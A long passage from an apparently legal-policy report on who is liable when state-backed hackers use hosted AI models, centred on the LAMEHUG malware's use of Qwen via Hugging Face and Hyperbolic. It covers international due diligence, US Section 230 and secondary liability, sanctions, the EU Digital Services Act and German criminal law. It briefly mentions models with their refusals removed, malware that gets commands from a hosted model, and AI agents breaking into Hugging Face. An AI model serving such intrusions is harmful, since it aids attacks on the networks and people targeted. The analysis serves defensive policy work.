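Russia is both the suspected sponsor of LAMEHUG and the state where the hackers presumably work, so a breach of due diligence would be the less serious claim against it. Simonovich associates APT28 with Unit 26165 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Chatham House explains that the GRU is an organ of the Russian state, so Russia is responsible for whatever GRU units do in their official capacity. A victim who can prove that a GRU unit ran the operation need not show that anyone in Moscow ordered it.

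There is also little point in asking a sponsoring state to investigate its own agents, because the notification procedure that UN experts described in 2021 depends on some good faith from the government that receives the complaint.

Due diligence becomes useful when the victim cannot prove the link between the hackers and a state. In *The Attribution of Omissions*, Schmid and Erceiş (2023) examined how governments describe due diligence in their national positions and found considerable confusion. Some governments treat it as an alternative to the law of state responsibility when attribution is impossible. Schmid and Erceiş argue that attribution is still necessary but easy, because the conduct in question is the failure of the state's own authorities to act.

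*Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a group of contractors that ran a scanning platform and a relay for hackers from 2018 to 2026. The group worked for a company in Nanjing whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the army. The law of attribution requires proof that the ministry or the army directed a particular intrusion, and the business relationship alone would not prove that. But China would find it difficult to claim that it had no reason to know about a business that served its own security services for eight years.

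This fallback has a weakness in the LAMEHUG case because all the visible machines were outside Russia. Ukraine would have to prove that people in Russia were operating them, probably with much the same intelligence that links the attack to the GRU. An attacker that hides its location well can avoid both charges, and suspicion then falls on the states whose servers it used.

### What counts as proof

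The state that makes a claim must normally prove it. Some scholars would reverse this in cyberspace and make a state show that it was not responsible for an attack from its infrastructure, since it has better access to the facts. Chen and colleagues find no such rule in existing law. A reversal would also be unfair to states like those where the LAMEHUG hackers took over legitimate servers, because a poor state might be unable to prove what happened on a machine it did not know about.

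The Court usually relaxes the method of proof without shifting the burden of proof. In Corfu Channel, it let Britain rely on indirect evidence because Albania had exclusive control of the direct evidence.

This allowance fits an AI host less well, because the records belong to a private company, which may delete them under an ordinary retention policy before any official hears of the attack. Missing logs are therefore weak evidence against the host state. They would be much stronger evidence if the victim had sent a precise notice and the government could have ordered the company to preserve its records but let them expire without explanation. Albania's failure to open any inquiry similarly counted against it.

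A court may also decline to draw an inference when a state withholds evidence. In the Bosnian Genocide case, Serbia produced minutes of its Supreme Defence Council with passages blacked out. The Court did not order Serbia to hand over the full text, and it did not treat the redactions as proof of what Bosnia alleged.

How strong the evidence must be depends on how serious the charge is. For the gravest accusations, the Court has required "fully conclusive" evidence. For Serbia's alleged failure to prevent the genocide, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation. A claim that the United States responded too slowly to a report about document theft would be much less serious, so a court might accept something closer to the balance of probabilities. This is a guess, because no international court has yet decided a due diligence claim about hacking.

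Most disputes would never reach a court. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented, and Russia, China and the United States do not generally accept its jurisdiction in advance. The Chinese and European lawyers in Chen's group disagree about how much evidence a state needs before it takes countermeasures. The Chinese members want a minimum level, while the European members find no prescribed standard but warn that a state which acts on a mistaken attribution may itself break the law. Both views give a government good reason to want stronger evidence for a harsher response.

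A state can also use evidence that it obtained unlawfully. The Court held that the British minesweeping of November 1946 had violated Albania's sovereignty, yet it relied on the mines that the navy had recovered. A victim state that broke into a host's servers to copy the logs might also be able to use them, though it would be responsible for the break-in.

### Notice and the demand to stop

A state that wants to invoke another's responsibility must give it notice of the claim. The notice can specify what the other state should do to end the breach and what form reparation should take. For LAMEHUG, a useful message to the United States would have contained the prompts, the forwarding address, the times of known requests and any tokens recovered from the malware. It would also have removed any doubt about what the United States knew.

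A state responsible for a continuing breach must stop it. If the breach is a failure of due diligence, the state must start making the required effort, but it need not guarantee that the hackers will go away. Once the companies had closed the accounts and the authorities had followed up, Ukraine could have demanded nothing more on this point, even if APT28 had moved to another host the next day. Most cases involving a cooperative host state would probably end once the state had made that effort.

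### Reparation and the problem of causation

A responsible state owes full reparation for the injury its breach caused. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, distinguishes factual causation, which means the harm would not have occurred without the conduct, from legal causation, which means the connection was direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility.

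Claims for compensation over a lack of due diligence often fail on causation. In the Bosnian Genocide case, the International Court of Justice could not conclude with sufficient certainty that Serbia would have averted the genocide by doing its duty to prevent it, so the Court declared that Serbia had broken the law but awarded Bosnia no compensation.

In Corfu Channel, by contrast, a warning from Albania would very probably have kept the British ships out of the minefield. The Court set compensation at £843,947 and did not reduce it, even though someone else had laid the mines. A host state therefore can't argue that the hackers alone caused the damage, since its duty was to do something about other people's acts. Albania refused to pay, however, and the two states settled only in the 1990s.

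Ukraine could not meet the test against the United States on the known facts. The hackers had probably stolen some of the documents before 17 July. For later thefts, they could have switched to another host or put ordinary commands back into the code, and Google saw them change their program repeatedly. Causation would be easier to prove if an attack depended on one provider for days and the host state ignored a precise warning while the provider still had time to cut off the attackers.

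Marques argues that a state that deploys AI cannot call an attack on its system unforeseeable when the technique is already well documented. This argument concerns a state's own operations, but similar reasoning could apply to a host state. Since July 2025, no government with a large AI industry can plausibly claim that it could not foresee malware calling a hosted model.

Some losses are too remote to be compensated, even when a breach is clear. The *Alabama* tribunal rejected American claims for higher insurance premiums, the transfer of merchant ships to the British flag and the prolongation of the war. A hacking victim that asked a host state to pay for the diplomatic or military consequences of stolen documents would face the same objection.

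### Countermeasures and their limits

If a state breaches a binding duty and refuses to comply, the victim state may respond with countermeasures, such as suspending its obligations under a trade agreement. Before doing so, it must normally call on the other state to comply, announce what it intends to do and offer to negotiate, although it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. The measures must not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. They should be reversible as far as possible and must end when the other state complies.

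Countermeasures must also be aimed at the state that committed the breach. Russia's conduct would not entitle Ukraine to disable a server in California, even one responding to requests from Russian malware. The United States would have to have committed a separate breach, and Ukraine's response would have to be proportionate to the injury from American inaction, which is likely to be much smaller than the injury from the whole attack. In an extreme case, a victim might plead necessity, though document theft would almost never qualify. Necessity can excuse an otherwise unlawful act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger.

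A victim state that retaliates on the basis of a factual mistake bears the consequences. AI hosting makes such mistakes more likely because one request can involve a company in one country, a partner in a second and a machine in a third. If a government retaliated against the United States and then learned that the relevant machine was in Europe, or that the American authorities had already acted, it could be the only state in breach of international law.

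### Sanctions, seizures and prosecutions

A victim state can always use retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts. Chatham House gives diplomatic protests and expulsions as examples, and also discusses sanctions such as freezing the assets of individual hackers. Retorsion requires no proof of a breach, so a victim state can use it even against a state that regards due diligence as a voluntary norm. A government could also restrict its own agencies' use of a host that ignores complaints, if no trade agreement forbids it.

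States can also act against attackers' infrastructure within their own jurisdiction. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the internet domains of the scanning platform and relay that served the Chinese contractor group, without having to establish that China had breached any international duty. A host state has similar power over an account with an inference host. But a model on the hackers' own hardware has no domain or account to seize. Lee argues that Chinese AI companies worsen the problem by not reporting criminal use of their products.

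Criminal prosecution does not require attributing an attack to a state, because it concerns individuals. In December 2025 the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court published a policy on crimes committed by computer. Ukraine's security service has said it is submitting evidence of possible war crimes in attacks on Kyivstar, the country's largest telephone operator. According to Chatham House, the heads of Russian hosting companies that provide essential services for military attacks could also be liable. The manager of an AI host who knew nothing of the hackers would be far less likely to be liable, and copying a ministry's documents is unlikely to be a war crime in any case.

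## When is a host legally liable for what users do with a model?

Hosts are rarely liable for an intrusion they did not know about, and in the United States they may not be liable even after a warning. Sanctions law is the main exception. No court appears to have ruled on whether a model repository is liable for hacking, so lawyers must reason from cases about video recorders, music downloads, terrorism and car software.

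The international duty of due diligence binds states, not companies, so it does not fill this gap. If American officials ignored a warning about Hugging Face, Ukraine might have a claim against the United States, but it would have none against the company, whose duties come from domestic law.

Victims cannot sue a company in an American court over breaches of international law. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), followers of the religious movement Falun Gong accused Cisco of building surveillance technology that helped the Chinese government find and persecute them. They relied on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims over violations of international law. The Court held that judges may not create new claims under this statute, which also rules out liability under it for aiding such violations. A Ukrainian official whose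 files LAMEHUG copied would therefore need a claim under ordinary American law. Such a victim has a reason to sue a company because foreign states are generally immune from lawsuits.

### Section 230 and the output of a model

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is the main American safe harbour for online services. It prevents courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It applies to private lawsuits and civil cases brought by the government, but not to federal criminal prosecutions.

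The case most similar to that of a model repository is the Second Circuit's *United States v. EZ Lynk* (2025). EZ Lynk sold a system that let drivers download vehicle software from the company's cloud storage. Outsiders wrote the software, and many of the programs disabled emissions controls. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) describes the system as a type of app store. The trial judge dismissed the government's case because EZ Lynk had not written the programs.

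The appeals court revived the case. A company loses Section 230 protection if it "directly and materially" contributed to what made the content unlawful, and the government had alleged enough to meet that test. EZ Lynk had shown its system before launch to two technicians who later wrote such programs. Its support staff had reportedly helped drivers install them, and EPIC's *Sanity Prevails* adds that the company ran a support group with emissions defeat technicians. The court had to assume the allegations were true, so it did not find EZ Lynk liable.

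Hugging Face stores Qwen much as EZ Lynk stored other people's software, but there is no sign that it helped anyone adapt the model for hacking. Section 230 would therefore probably protect it against a claim over the file. A warning would not change this, because the protection does not require a host to remove content after being warned. A repository whose staff helped users build a model for breaking into networks would be in a position much closer to EZ Lynk's.

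**Inference hosts.** An inference host's legal position is less certain because the host's own machine generates the model's answer. *Reason* describes the chatbot as the speaker. According to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a Supreme Court hearing that Section 230 would not protect AI chatbots. A lawyer interviewed by Fortune (2025) expected courts to extend its protection as far as possible. Senator Ted Cruz blocked a bill by Senator Josh Hawley that would have denied this protection to AI companies.

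Two rulings from March 2026, both discussed in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026), give some idea of how judges may decide when a host is liable. The plaintiffs had lost money or had their likenesses misused in share scams that criminals advertised on Facebook. In Bouck, they alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text, and the judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. In Suddeth, they alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' advertisements, and the same judge held that Section 230 barred the claims. Meta still won Bouck in June, because federal securities law barred the plaintiffs' state-law claims.

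As an inference host for an open-weight model, Hyperbolic could argue that Alibaba and the hackers provided the content, since it only ran the model, while Alibaba had trained the weights and the hackers had written the prompts. Meta lacked this argument because it supplied the tool that wrote the text. But under the statute, anyone responsible even "in part" for creating information counts as its provider, and Hyperbolic's service generated commands that neither Alibaba nor the hackers had written in advance.

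The host's better defence is that the commands were not unlawful in themselves, since system administrators use the same ones. LAMEHUG was unlawful because it ran them on other people's computers without permission. A host could therefore have created the text without contributing to what made the operation illegal. The victim might answer that the complaint is about serving a hacker rather than publishing text, in which case Section 230 may not apply at all.

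This uncertainty is expensive even for a host that eventually wins. In August, the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that a company cannot immediately appeal when a judge denies it immunity under Section 230 (Cope, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms...*). Hyperbolic, as a Californian company, might have to go through a whole case before an appeals court considered whether it was immune.

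Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* reports that a federal trial court in California ruled in 2024 that a website did not lose its legal protection by moderating content with AI. The ruling gives some reassurance to hosts that use AI to screen for abuse.

Some plaintiffs avoid the dispute over publishing by treating the model as a defective product. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*, a court allowed such claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies without addressing Section 230. A hacked ministry would find this approach less useful, because it would have to explain why a programming model that writes working commands is defective.

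### From video recorders to Cox v. Sony

A victim who overcomes Section 230 must still show that the host is legally responsible for someone else's wrongdoing. The Supreme Court has considered this kind of responsibility at length in copyright cases about products and services that have both lawful and unlawful uses, though those cases do not govern claims about hacking.

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) traces the rule back to the Betamax case of 1984. Film companies wanted to hold Sony liable because some people used its video recorders to copy films illegally. The Court refused, because the recorders were capable of substantial lawful uses, such as recording a programme to watch later.

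In the 2005 Grokster case, the US Supreme Court held a distributor of file-sharing software liable for its users' copyright infringement, even though the software also had lawful uses. The company had encouraged the infringement, for example by marketing its software to users of Napster, a similar program for sharing music.

The Court decided Cox v. Sony on 25 March 2026. Cox provides internet connections to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, it received 163,148 notices listing the network addresses of subscribers whose connections people had used to share music illegally. The record companies pointed out that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion.

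All nine justices agreed that Cox was not contributorily liable for its subscribers' copyright infringement. Under the majority's rule, set out in the text of the judgment on FindLaw, a service provider is contributorily liable for a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it. Knowing about the infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, notes that the majority seems to have rejected the broader test of knowledge plus material contribution.

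If courts applied this rule to hacking, a repository that stored Qwen would not be liable, even after a warning, because the model has many lawful uses. An inference host would not be liable either, unless it advertised to hackers or designed its service for them. Even a model with its refusals removed has lawful uses, since security testers also need to write attack code. But a host that offered such a model and promised to ignore complaints from foreign governments would closely resemble Grokster.

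Courts are unlikely to apply the whole rule to hacking. The majority relied on the Court's earlier copyright cases and on the view that Congress normally says so expressly when it wants to make one person liable for another's acts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result but thought the majority had wrongly excluded liability for aiding and abetting. A hacking victim would probably rely on that type of liability.

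### Aiding and abetting after Taamneh

In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook, arguing that the companies had aided the attack by letting the group use their platforms. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that liability required conscious and culpable participation in the wrongdoing, with the aim of helping it succeed, and that the companies had treated Islamic State much like any other user. The Court said a company might still be liable if it provided a routine service in an unusual way or supplied a terrorist group with something especially dangerous.

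Sotomayor applied similar reasoning to Cox. Cox could learn from a notice which connection had been used, but not who in a household or hospital had used it. She also discussed the Court's 2025 decision to reject Mexico's claim against American gun manufacturers, which sold their guns through middlemen. She compared those middlemen to the regional internet companies that buy connections from Cox and resell them to thousands of people.

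Hyperbolic's position was similar if it received LAMEHUG's prompts only as part of the traffic from Hugging Face. Before a warning, neither company would be liable for aiding the hackers, since neither is known to have been aware of the operation. Both would have learned from the public notice of 17 July 2025 that hackers were using the service, but the notice did not identify the accounts. Hugging Face's position would have been roughly the same as Cox's, although Hugging Face could have looked for the accounts itself.

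A private notice with the tokens and prompts would put an inference host in a weaker position than Cox, because the host would know which accounts were part of a particular operation and could check the requests as they came in. Sotomayor explained that common law can treat people as intending a result if they know it is substantially certain to follow from what they do. Her example was someone who hands over a gun knowing that the recipient will shoot somebody. A host that kept answering the identified accounts would help the intrusion with each answer, which goes beyond failing to intervene.

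The victim might still lose. In Taamneh, the Court was reluctant to find a duty to cut off customers who misuse a general service, and a host might argue that it needed time to check the warning. A host that confirmed the warning and kept the account open for the money would be much harder to excuse.

A warning changes a repository's position less than an inference host's. If the group already has the file, the repository doesn't help it further by leaving the file available to others. A compute provider is more like an inference host, since it can close a customer's account during the attack.

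**Does a filter's flag count as the host's knowledge?** A host may have an automated filter that flags a suspicious prompt without any employee reading it. In Bouck, Meta argued that it did not know about the fraudulent advertisements because software had reviewed them. The judge rejected this argument because Meta had chosen to use the software. Goldman thinks the judge dealt with a difficult question superficially. If other courts follow the ruling, a host with a filter could face a greater risk of liability than a host that never checks prompts, which would discourage hosts from using filters.

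The judge also rejected the claim that Meta's ban on fraudulent advertisements was a promise to prevent them. Victims are therefore unlikely to have a contractual claim against a host that bans hacking but fails to enforce the ban.

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue a person who violates it, but its provision on civil lawsuits does not mention people who aid the violator. In Cisco, the Supreme Court held that a similar omission was enough to rule out liability for aiding torture under the Torture Victim Protection Act. Courts may well read the hacking statute the same way, so a victim suing a host might have to rely on state law.

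It would also be difficult to treat the host as the hacker. In a summer 2026 ruling that Techdirt discusses, the Ninth Circuit held that under the hacking statute a person, not an AI agent, accesses a computer. It can be hard to tell which person that is. In LAMEHUG, the obvious answer is the hackers, because their malware ran the commands and the hosts only returned text. The argument for treating a company as the hacker would be stronger if its hosted agent had logged into the victim's network itself.

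Federal prosecutors can charge someone who intentionally aids a crime, and Section 230 would not stop them. But they would have to prove that someone at the host meant to help the hackers.

### Sanctions without a duty to monitor

Sanctions can make a host liable without proof that it intended to help or knew whom it was serving. The United States has had Russia's GRU on its sanctions list since December 2016, so American companies may not provide it with services. Civil liability is strict, so the Treasury can fine a company that did not recognise its customer, but a criminal conviction requires a wilful violation. In 2020 Amazon paid $134,523 to settle apparent sanctions violations caused by problems with its screening.

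Strict liability under sanctions law gives a host a reason to check customers' names, payment details and locations, and to close an account promptly when a government links it to a listed organisation. No sanctions rule requires the host to read prompts.

If the GRU ran LAMEHUG, Hugging Face and Hyperbolic may have unknowingly provided it with a prohibited service. The Treasury would be unlikely to fine them for the period before the warning, especially if the hackers used stolen tokens, because it considers a company's knowledge and precautions. A company that knowingly continued to serve the hackers would face a far more serious case.

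American sanctions law exempts informational materials, and a repository could argue in its defence that this covers weights anyone can download for free. Nobody appears to have tested this argument.

EU sanctions law is more lenient towards companies that act unknowingly. In October 2020 the EU sanctioned the GRU centre also known as Unit 26165, to which Simonovich links APT28. EU companies may not make funds or economic resources available to it, but they are not liable if they did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were doing so. These rules could matter to Nebius, the Amsterdam company whose service produced LAMEHUG's decoy images, although it is debatable whether generating an image for someone counts as providing an economic resource.

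Sanctions apply only to listed people and organisations and to those they own or act through. The United States has listed some companies that support Chinese hacking, such as Integrity Technology Group in January 2025. A hacking group that uses an unlisted contractor, or that nobody has identified, may not be covered.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to online services that people in the EU use, even if the company is based elsewhere. Under Article 6, a hosting service is not liable for what its users store if it does not actually know of illegal activity or content. To be exempt from damages claims, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it must act quickly to remove the content or block access to it.

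Article 8 prohibits governments and courts from imposing a general duty on these services to monitor what they store or to look for illegal activity. Article 16 requires hosting services to let anyone report illegal content. A notice should explain why the content is illegal, say exactly where it is, and normally identify the sender. The host counts as knowing about the content only if a diligent company could see that it was illegal without a detailed legal examination.

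These rules developed from the E-Commerce Directive of 2000. The EU's Court of Justice limited that directive's liability exemption to services with a neutral role, as *Filtering for Copyright Enforcement in Europe after the Sabam cases* (Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2012) describes. In Google France (2010), the Court described that role as technical, automatic and passive. In L'Oréal v eBay (2011), it held that an online marketplace has an active role, and loses the exemption, if it helps sellers improve or promote particular offers in a way that gives it knowledge of or control over those offers. Even a neutral service loses the exemption from damages if it knew facts that should have made the illegality clear to a diligent business.

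A repository that stores and indexes models for their developers is a hosting service. It would probably remain neutral if it ranked all models by popularity. If its staff helped a developer prepare and advertise a model for writing malware, it could hardly claim a passive role with respect to that model.

**Can weights be illegal content?** The DSA defines illegal content as information that violates EU or national law, either in itself or in relation to an activity. Directive 2013/40 requires EU states to prohibit the intentional distribution of a program designed or adapted mainly for hacking, if the distributor intends others to use it that way. A model trained specifically to break into networks could meet this test, but Qwen2.5-Coder, which Alibaba released for programmers, does not.

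Models with their refusals removed are a harder case because the alteration makes misuse easier without making hacking the model's main purpose. A court would probably reject the argument that any model becomes illegal content "in relation to" an intrusion once hackers have used it, because a single misuse would then make the file illegal for everyone who uses it lawfully.

A notice from CERT-UA that hackers had used Qwen would therefore probably not oblige Hugging Face to delete the model in the EU. A notice showing where on the site stolen documents or a LAMEHUG sample were stored would be much more likely to trigger the duty to act.

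### Is an inference host a hosting service?

Under the DSA, hosting means storing information that a user provides, at that user's request. A compute provider fits this definition because it stores its customers' files. An inference host does not fit it well, because it usually chooses the model itself and returns new text in response to a prompt, so storage is at most a small part of the service. The exemption for companies that merely transmit information is also a poor fit, since it covers only those that do not select or modify what they transmit. That exemption might cover Hugging Face when it only forwards a prompt to Hyperbolic and returns the reply.

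An inference host therefore probably cannot rely on the exemption for its model's answers. The exemption could still cover weights that a customer uploads to the host, because the customer provides those. A European court might also regard the answers as the host's own content. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) summarises an article on a German case in which the court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. But a hacking victim's complaint would be about how someone used the model's answers, rather than about the text itself.

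A host that loses the DSA's exemption is liable only if the victim has a claim against it under national law, because the DSA only limits liability that arises under other laws. That claim would usually be weak when the user is unknown.

An inference host outside the DSA's categories would also lose Article 8's protection against general monitoring, but courts would still have to respect privacy and proportionality. The Court of Justice considered similar limits in Scarlet v Sabam. A Belgian rights organisation wanted an internet provider to filter all its customers' traffic indefinitely and at the provider's expense, and the Court held that EU law did not allow such an order. Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius think narrower filters may still be possible, and note that courts can issue orders even against companies exempt from liability. An order to look for LAMEHUG's known prompts for a few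 weeks would be far easier to defend than an order to inspect every prompt for signs of hacking.

### What German criminal law suggests

*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines in detail how people who supply AI models could be criminally liable when a user generates illegal images of children. German prosecutors, legal scholars and computer scientists wrote the study. The prosecutors and legal scholars analysed a series of hypothetical cases separately and then resolved their differences. Their conclusions are an interpretation of German law, not court rulings.

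Under German law, the user is the main offender. The person legally responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding and abetting, but a company cannot commit a crime. The supplier must act intentionally, though foreseeing the crime and accepting that it may happen can be enough. This standard is easier to meet than the one the American Supreme Court applied in Taamneh. If a third party has altered the model, liability shifts mainly to whoever altered it last, because the original developer is further removed from the crime.

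The study also distinguishes between downloads and hosted services. A downloaded model needs state-of-the-art safeguards when the user obtains it, while a hosted service needs them at every request because the supplier can still update the model. Good safeguards make liability unlikely, while missing or outdated ones may suggest that the supplier accepted the risk. A ban on misuse in the terms of use offers no protection and may even help prove that the supplier foresaw the crime. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues recommend hosted models over downloads because the supplier can correct them later.

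The reasoning about access applies fairly well to intrusions. If the manager of a German inference host kept serving an attacker after a precise warning, the manager would find it hard to deny having accepted the risk. Someone who had only uploaded a general model months earlier would have a much better defence. German courts are also cautious about punishing ordinary business conduct when the supplier merely thought a crime was possible.

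The comparison fails in other respects. The images are illegal in themselves, so a supplier can recognise the crime from the output, but LAMEHUG's prompts and commands looked like ordinary administration. Developers can also leave abusive images out of their training data without making the model much less useful, whereas removing hacking skills would take away something defenders need. A standard of state-of-the-art safeguards is therefore much harder to define for hacking.

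Section 202c of the German Criminal Code separately punishes people who prepare certain computer crimes by making or distributing programs whose purpose is to commit them. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court held that a program is not covered merely because people can use it for hacking as well as for lawful work. That would protect someone who publishes a general programming model. Germany can prosecute offences involving abuse images even if they took place abroad and no German was involved, but it has no such general power over hacking.

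### What knowledge triggers a duty

The table shows what a host would need to know before it had to act or risked liability. Most entries are predictions, because courts have not applied these rules to state-sponsored intrusions that used open-weight models.

| Host | American civil claims | American sanctions | EU Digital Services Act | German criminal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | Knowledge alone is probably not enough; the host would have to encourage or assist the hacking | No knowledge needed for a fine, but public downloads may be exempt | Knowledge that a particular file is illegal, which a general-purpose model probably is not | Foreseeing and accepting the crime at the time of the download |
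| Inference host | Possibly knowledge of the account and the operation, if the host continues to serve it | No knowledge needed for a fine; a wilful violation is a crime | Probably no exemption for the model's answers, so national law decides | Foreseeing and accepting the crime at the time of each request |
| Compute provider | Possibly knowledge of the customer and the operation, if the host continues to rent out the machine | No knowledge needed for a fine; a wilful violation is a crime | Knowledge that the customer is storing illegal content or using the service for illegal activity | Foreseeing and accepting the crime while the customer rents the machine |

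## What can a host reasonably be asked to do?

A host can most reasonably be asked to respond quickly to a specific warning by checking it, preserving the records and cutting off the account. An inference host can also look for abuse in its own traffic, though this reduces its users' privacy somewhat. Asking a repository to delete a general-purpose model is much harder to justify, since deletion would barely affect hackers who already have a copy.

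Most of what hosts now do is voluntary or follows from their own terms of service. The table lists the main options, including some that no law currently requires.

| Measure | Where it works | Cost | Effect on privacy | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identification | Compute providers, paid inference hosts | Checking documents; losing customers to less strict rivals | The host holds identity papers that thieves may steal | Stolen accounts, front companies, resellers |
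| Log retention | Inference hosts for prompts, every host for connection records | Secure storage; answering legal requests | Severe for prompts, moderate for connection records | Relays hide the user; logs expire before anyone sends a warning |
| Abuse detection | Inference hosts | Software, and analysts to review its alarms | Software, and sometimes staff, read prompts | Attack prompts can look like ordinary work |
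| Suspension on notice | Inference hosts, compute providers | Staff on call to verify warnings | Small if the host examines only the named account | False notices; the hackers open another account |
| Sharing threat information | Every host | Analysts' and lawyers' time | May expose people whose accounts hackers stole | Arrives too late, or leaks to the hackers |
| Gated downloads | Repositories | Little for a click-through form, more for a manual review | The repository learns who wants which model | An approved user passes the file on |
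| Removal of a model or variant | Repositories; inference hosts can stop running it | Lawful users lose it; the host has to handle appeals | Very little | Mirrored copies, new names |

### Customer identification and the American proposal

On 29 January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal relied on a 2021 executive order about foreign hackers who rent American servers, and on President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The companies would have had to collect each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and network addresses, and keep the records for two years after an account closed. They would also have had to make sure their foreign resellers ran similar checks. The department could have restricted a particular customer's accounts or accounts from a particular country,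 and could have exempted companies with a good programme against abuse.

The proposal is not binding. The department took comments until the end of April 2024 and does not appear to have issued a final rule. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the AI order, which had been the basis for a further duty to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in hacking. The identity checks depended mainly on the 2021 order, which stayed in force, so a later administration could still finish the rule.

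Even if the rule had been finalized, it would probably not have caught LAMEHUG. It covered services that let customers run software of their choice, such as compute providers. It would probably not have covered a repository or an inference host that offers a fixed menu of models. The reporting duty applied to training models, and APT28 used one that was already trained. A hacker using an American's stolen account would also have looked like a domestic customer.

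Identity checks make the most sense when a customer rents a lot of expensive hardware, because the provider already has a commercial relationship with the customer and can spread the cost. They are hard to justify for every free account. Hugging Face asks new users for an email address, a username and a full name, and asks for payment details only if they buy something. To verify everyone, it would have to collect identity documents from millions of students and hobbyists in order to hinder a few hackers, who could use another person's documents.

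### Logs, detection and early warnings

Prompts are the most useful and most sensitive records an inference host could keep. They can contain medical questions, company secrets or unpublished source code. Instead of storing every prompt in full, a host could keep only those its filters flag, as DigitalOcean does for one service, or store a hash of each prompt. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and identical texts produce identical codes. Hashes could have exposed LAMEHUG's repeated prompts without the host keeping readable copies. Comparing hashes would catch only careless hackers, though, because changing a single word produces a different hash.

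Filters that refuse suspicious requests can also hinder defenders. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face. When the company investigated, the safeguards of the hosted models it first tried blocked its forensic work, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, but did not treat the episode as an argument against safeguards. A host could exempt security teams from some filters, but it would need to verify who they are, and attackers would have a reason to steal their accounts.

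Detection that alerts a person is easier to justify than detection that blocks activity automatically. But it still requires staff who can tell an intrusion from a security test, and a small host may not have them.

Sharing information between companies may achieve more with fewer drawbacks. It is unclear whether Google alerted Hugging Face when it first saw LAMEHUG, weeks before the public notice. A private message then, with the prompts and any tokens from the malware, would have let Hugging Face search its logs before they expired. The message need not have included anything about ordinary users. Hosts need to take more care when they give information to investigators, because the account holder may be another victim.

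### What hosting companies do with warnings now

Little evidence exists about how AI hosts treat outside reports, but a study of ordinary web hosting gives some idea. In *Behind the Curtain*, Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025) interviewed people at 24 companies from 11 countries between August 2024 and June 2025. They grouped 175 companies by the services they offered, then recruited from across the groups. Twelve of the companies interviewed offered shared hosting, in which many websites use one server. Eight rented out virtual private servers, which resemble a small compute provider's product, and four were web agencies.

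Earlier studies had found that recipients fix only 20 to 30 per cent of the website vulnerabilities that researchers report to them, and Stivala and colleagues investigated why. Most of the hosting companies received such reports and could understand them, and they cared more about clear technical evidence than about who had sent the message. But they sharply distinguished attacks in progress from weaknesses that somebody might exploit later. Nearly all would remove phishing pages, malware or illegal content, and some would take the whole site offline. When a report concerned vulnerable software, they usually passed it to the customer and took no further action.

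The companies gave commercial and legal reasons for this. The fees for cheap hosting do not cover hours of repair work, and one participant described a "bajillion" support tickets a day. Contracts often make customers responsible for their own software. An employee who alters a customer's site may break it, and the company could then be liable. Some companies did more on principle, and one owner said, "We don't want our machines to attack other machines."

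The companies mostly monitored their systems to keep them running, so a hacked site that used a normal amount of computing power often went unnoticed. A model running steadily on a rented machine would look just as normal.

Stivala and colleagues spoke to only one person per company and did not test whether the companies did what they described. People willing to discuss security with researchers may also work for better-than-average hosts. Still, AI compute providers probably make the same distinction between live and potential attacks. A provider is likely to act if told of an attack from a customer's machine, but likely to do nothing if told only that a customer runs a model with its refusals removed. AI hardware also costs far more to rent than a basic website, so low prices are a weaker excuse for ignoring a detailed warning.

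### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

Repositories had to decide what to do about attack tools before AI models became useful to hackers. On 2 March 2021 Microsoft announced that a Chinese group was exploiting four previously unknown flaws in Exchange, its email server software. At least ten state-backed or similarly organised groups eventually used the flaws, according to Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities*. Vice's *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on GitHub* reports at least 30,000 hacked servers in the United States alone.

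On 10 March, after Microsoft had released a patch, an independent researcher named Nguyen Jang published a proof of concept on GitHub, code demonstrating an attack that combined two of the four flaws. It did not work as posted, but three researchers found that it worked after some adjustments. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed the code within hours, citing reports that it concerned a "recently disclosed vulnerability that is being actively exploited".

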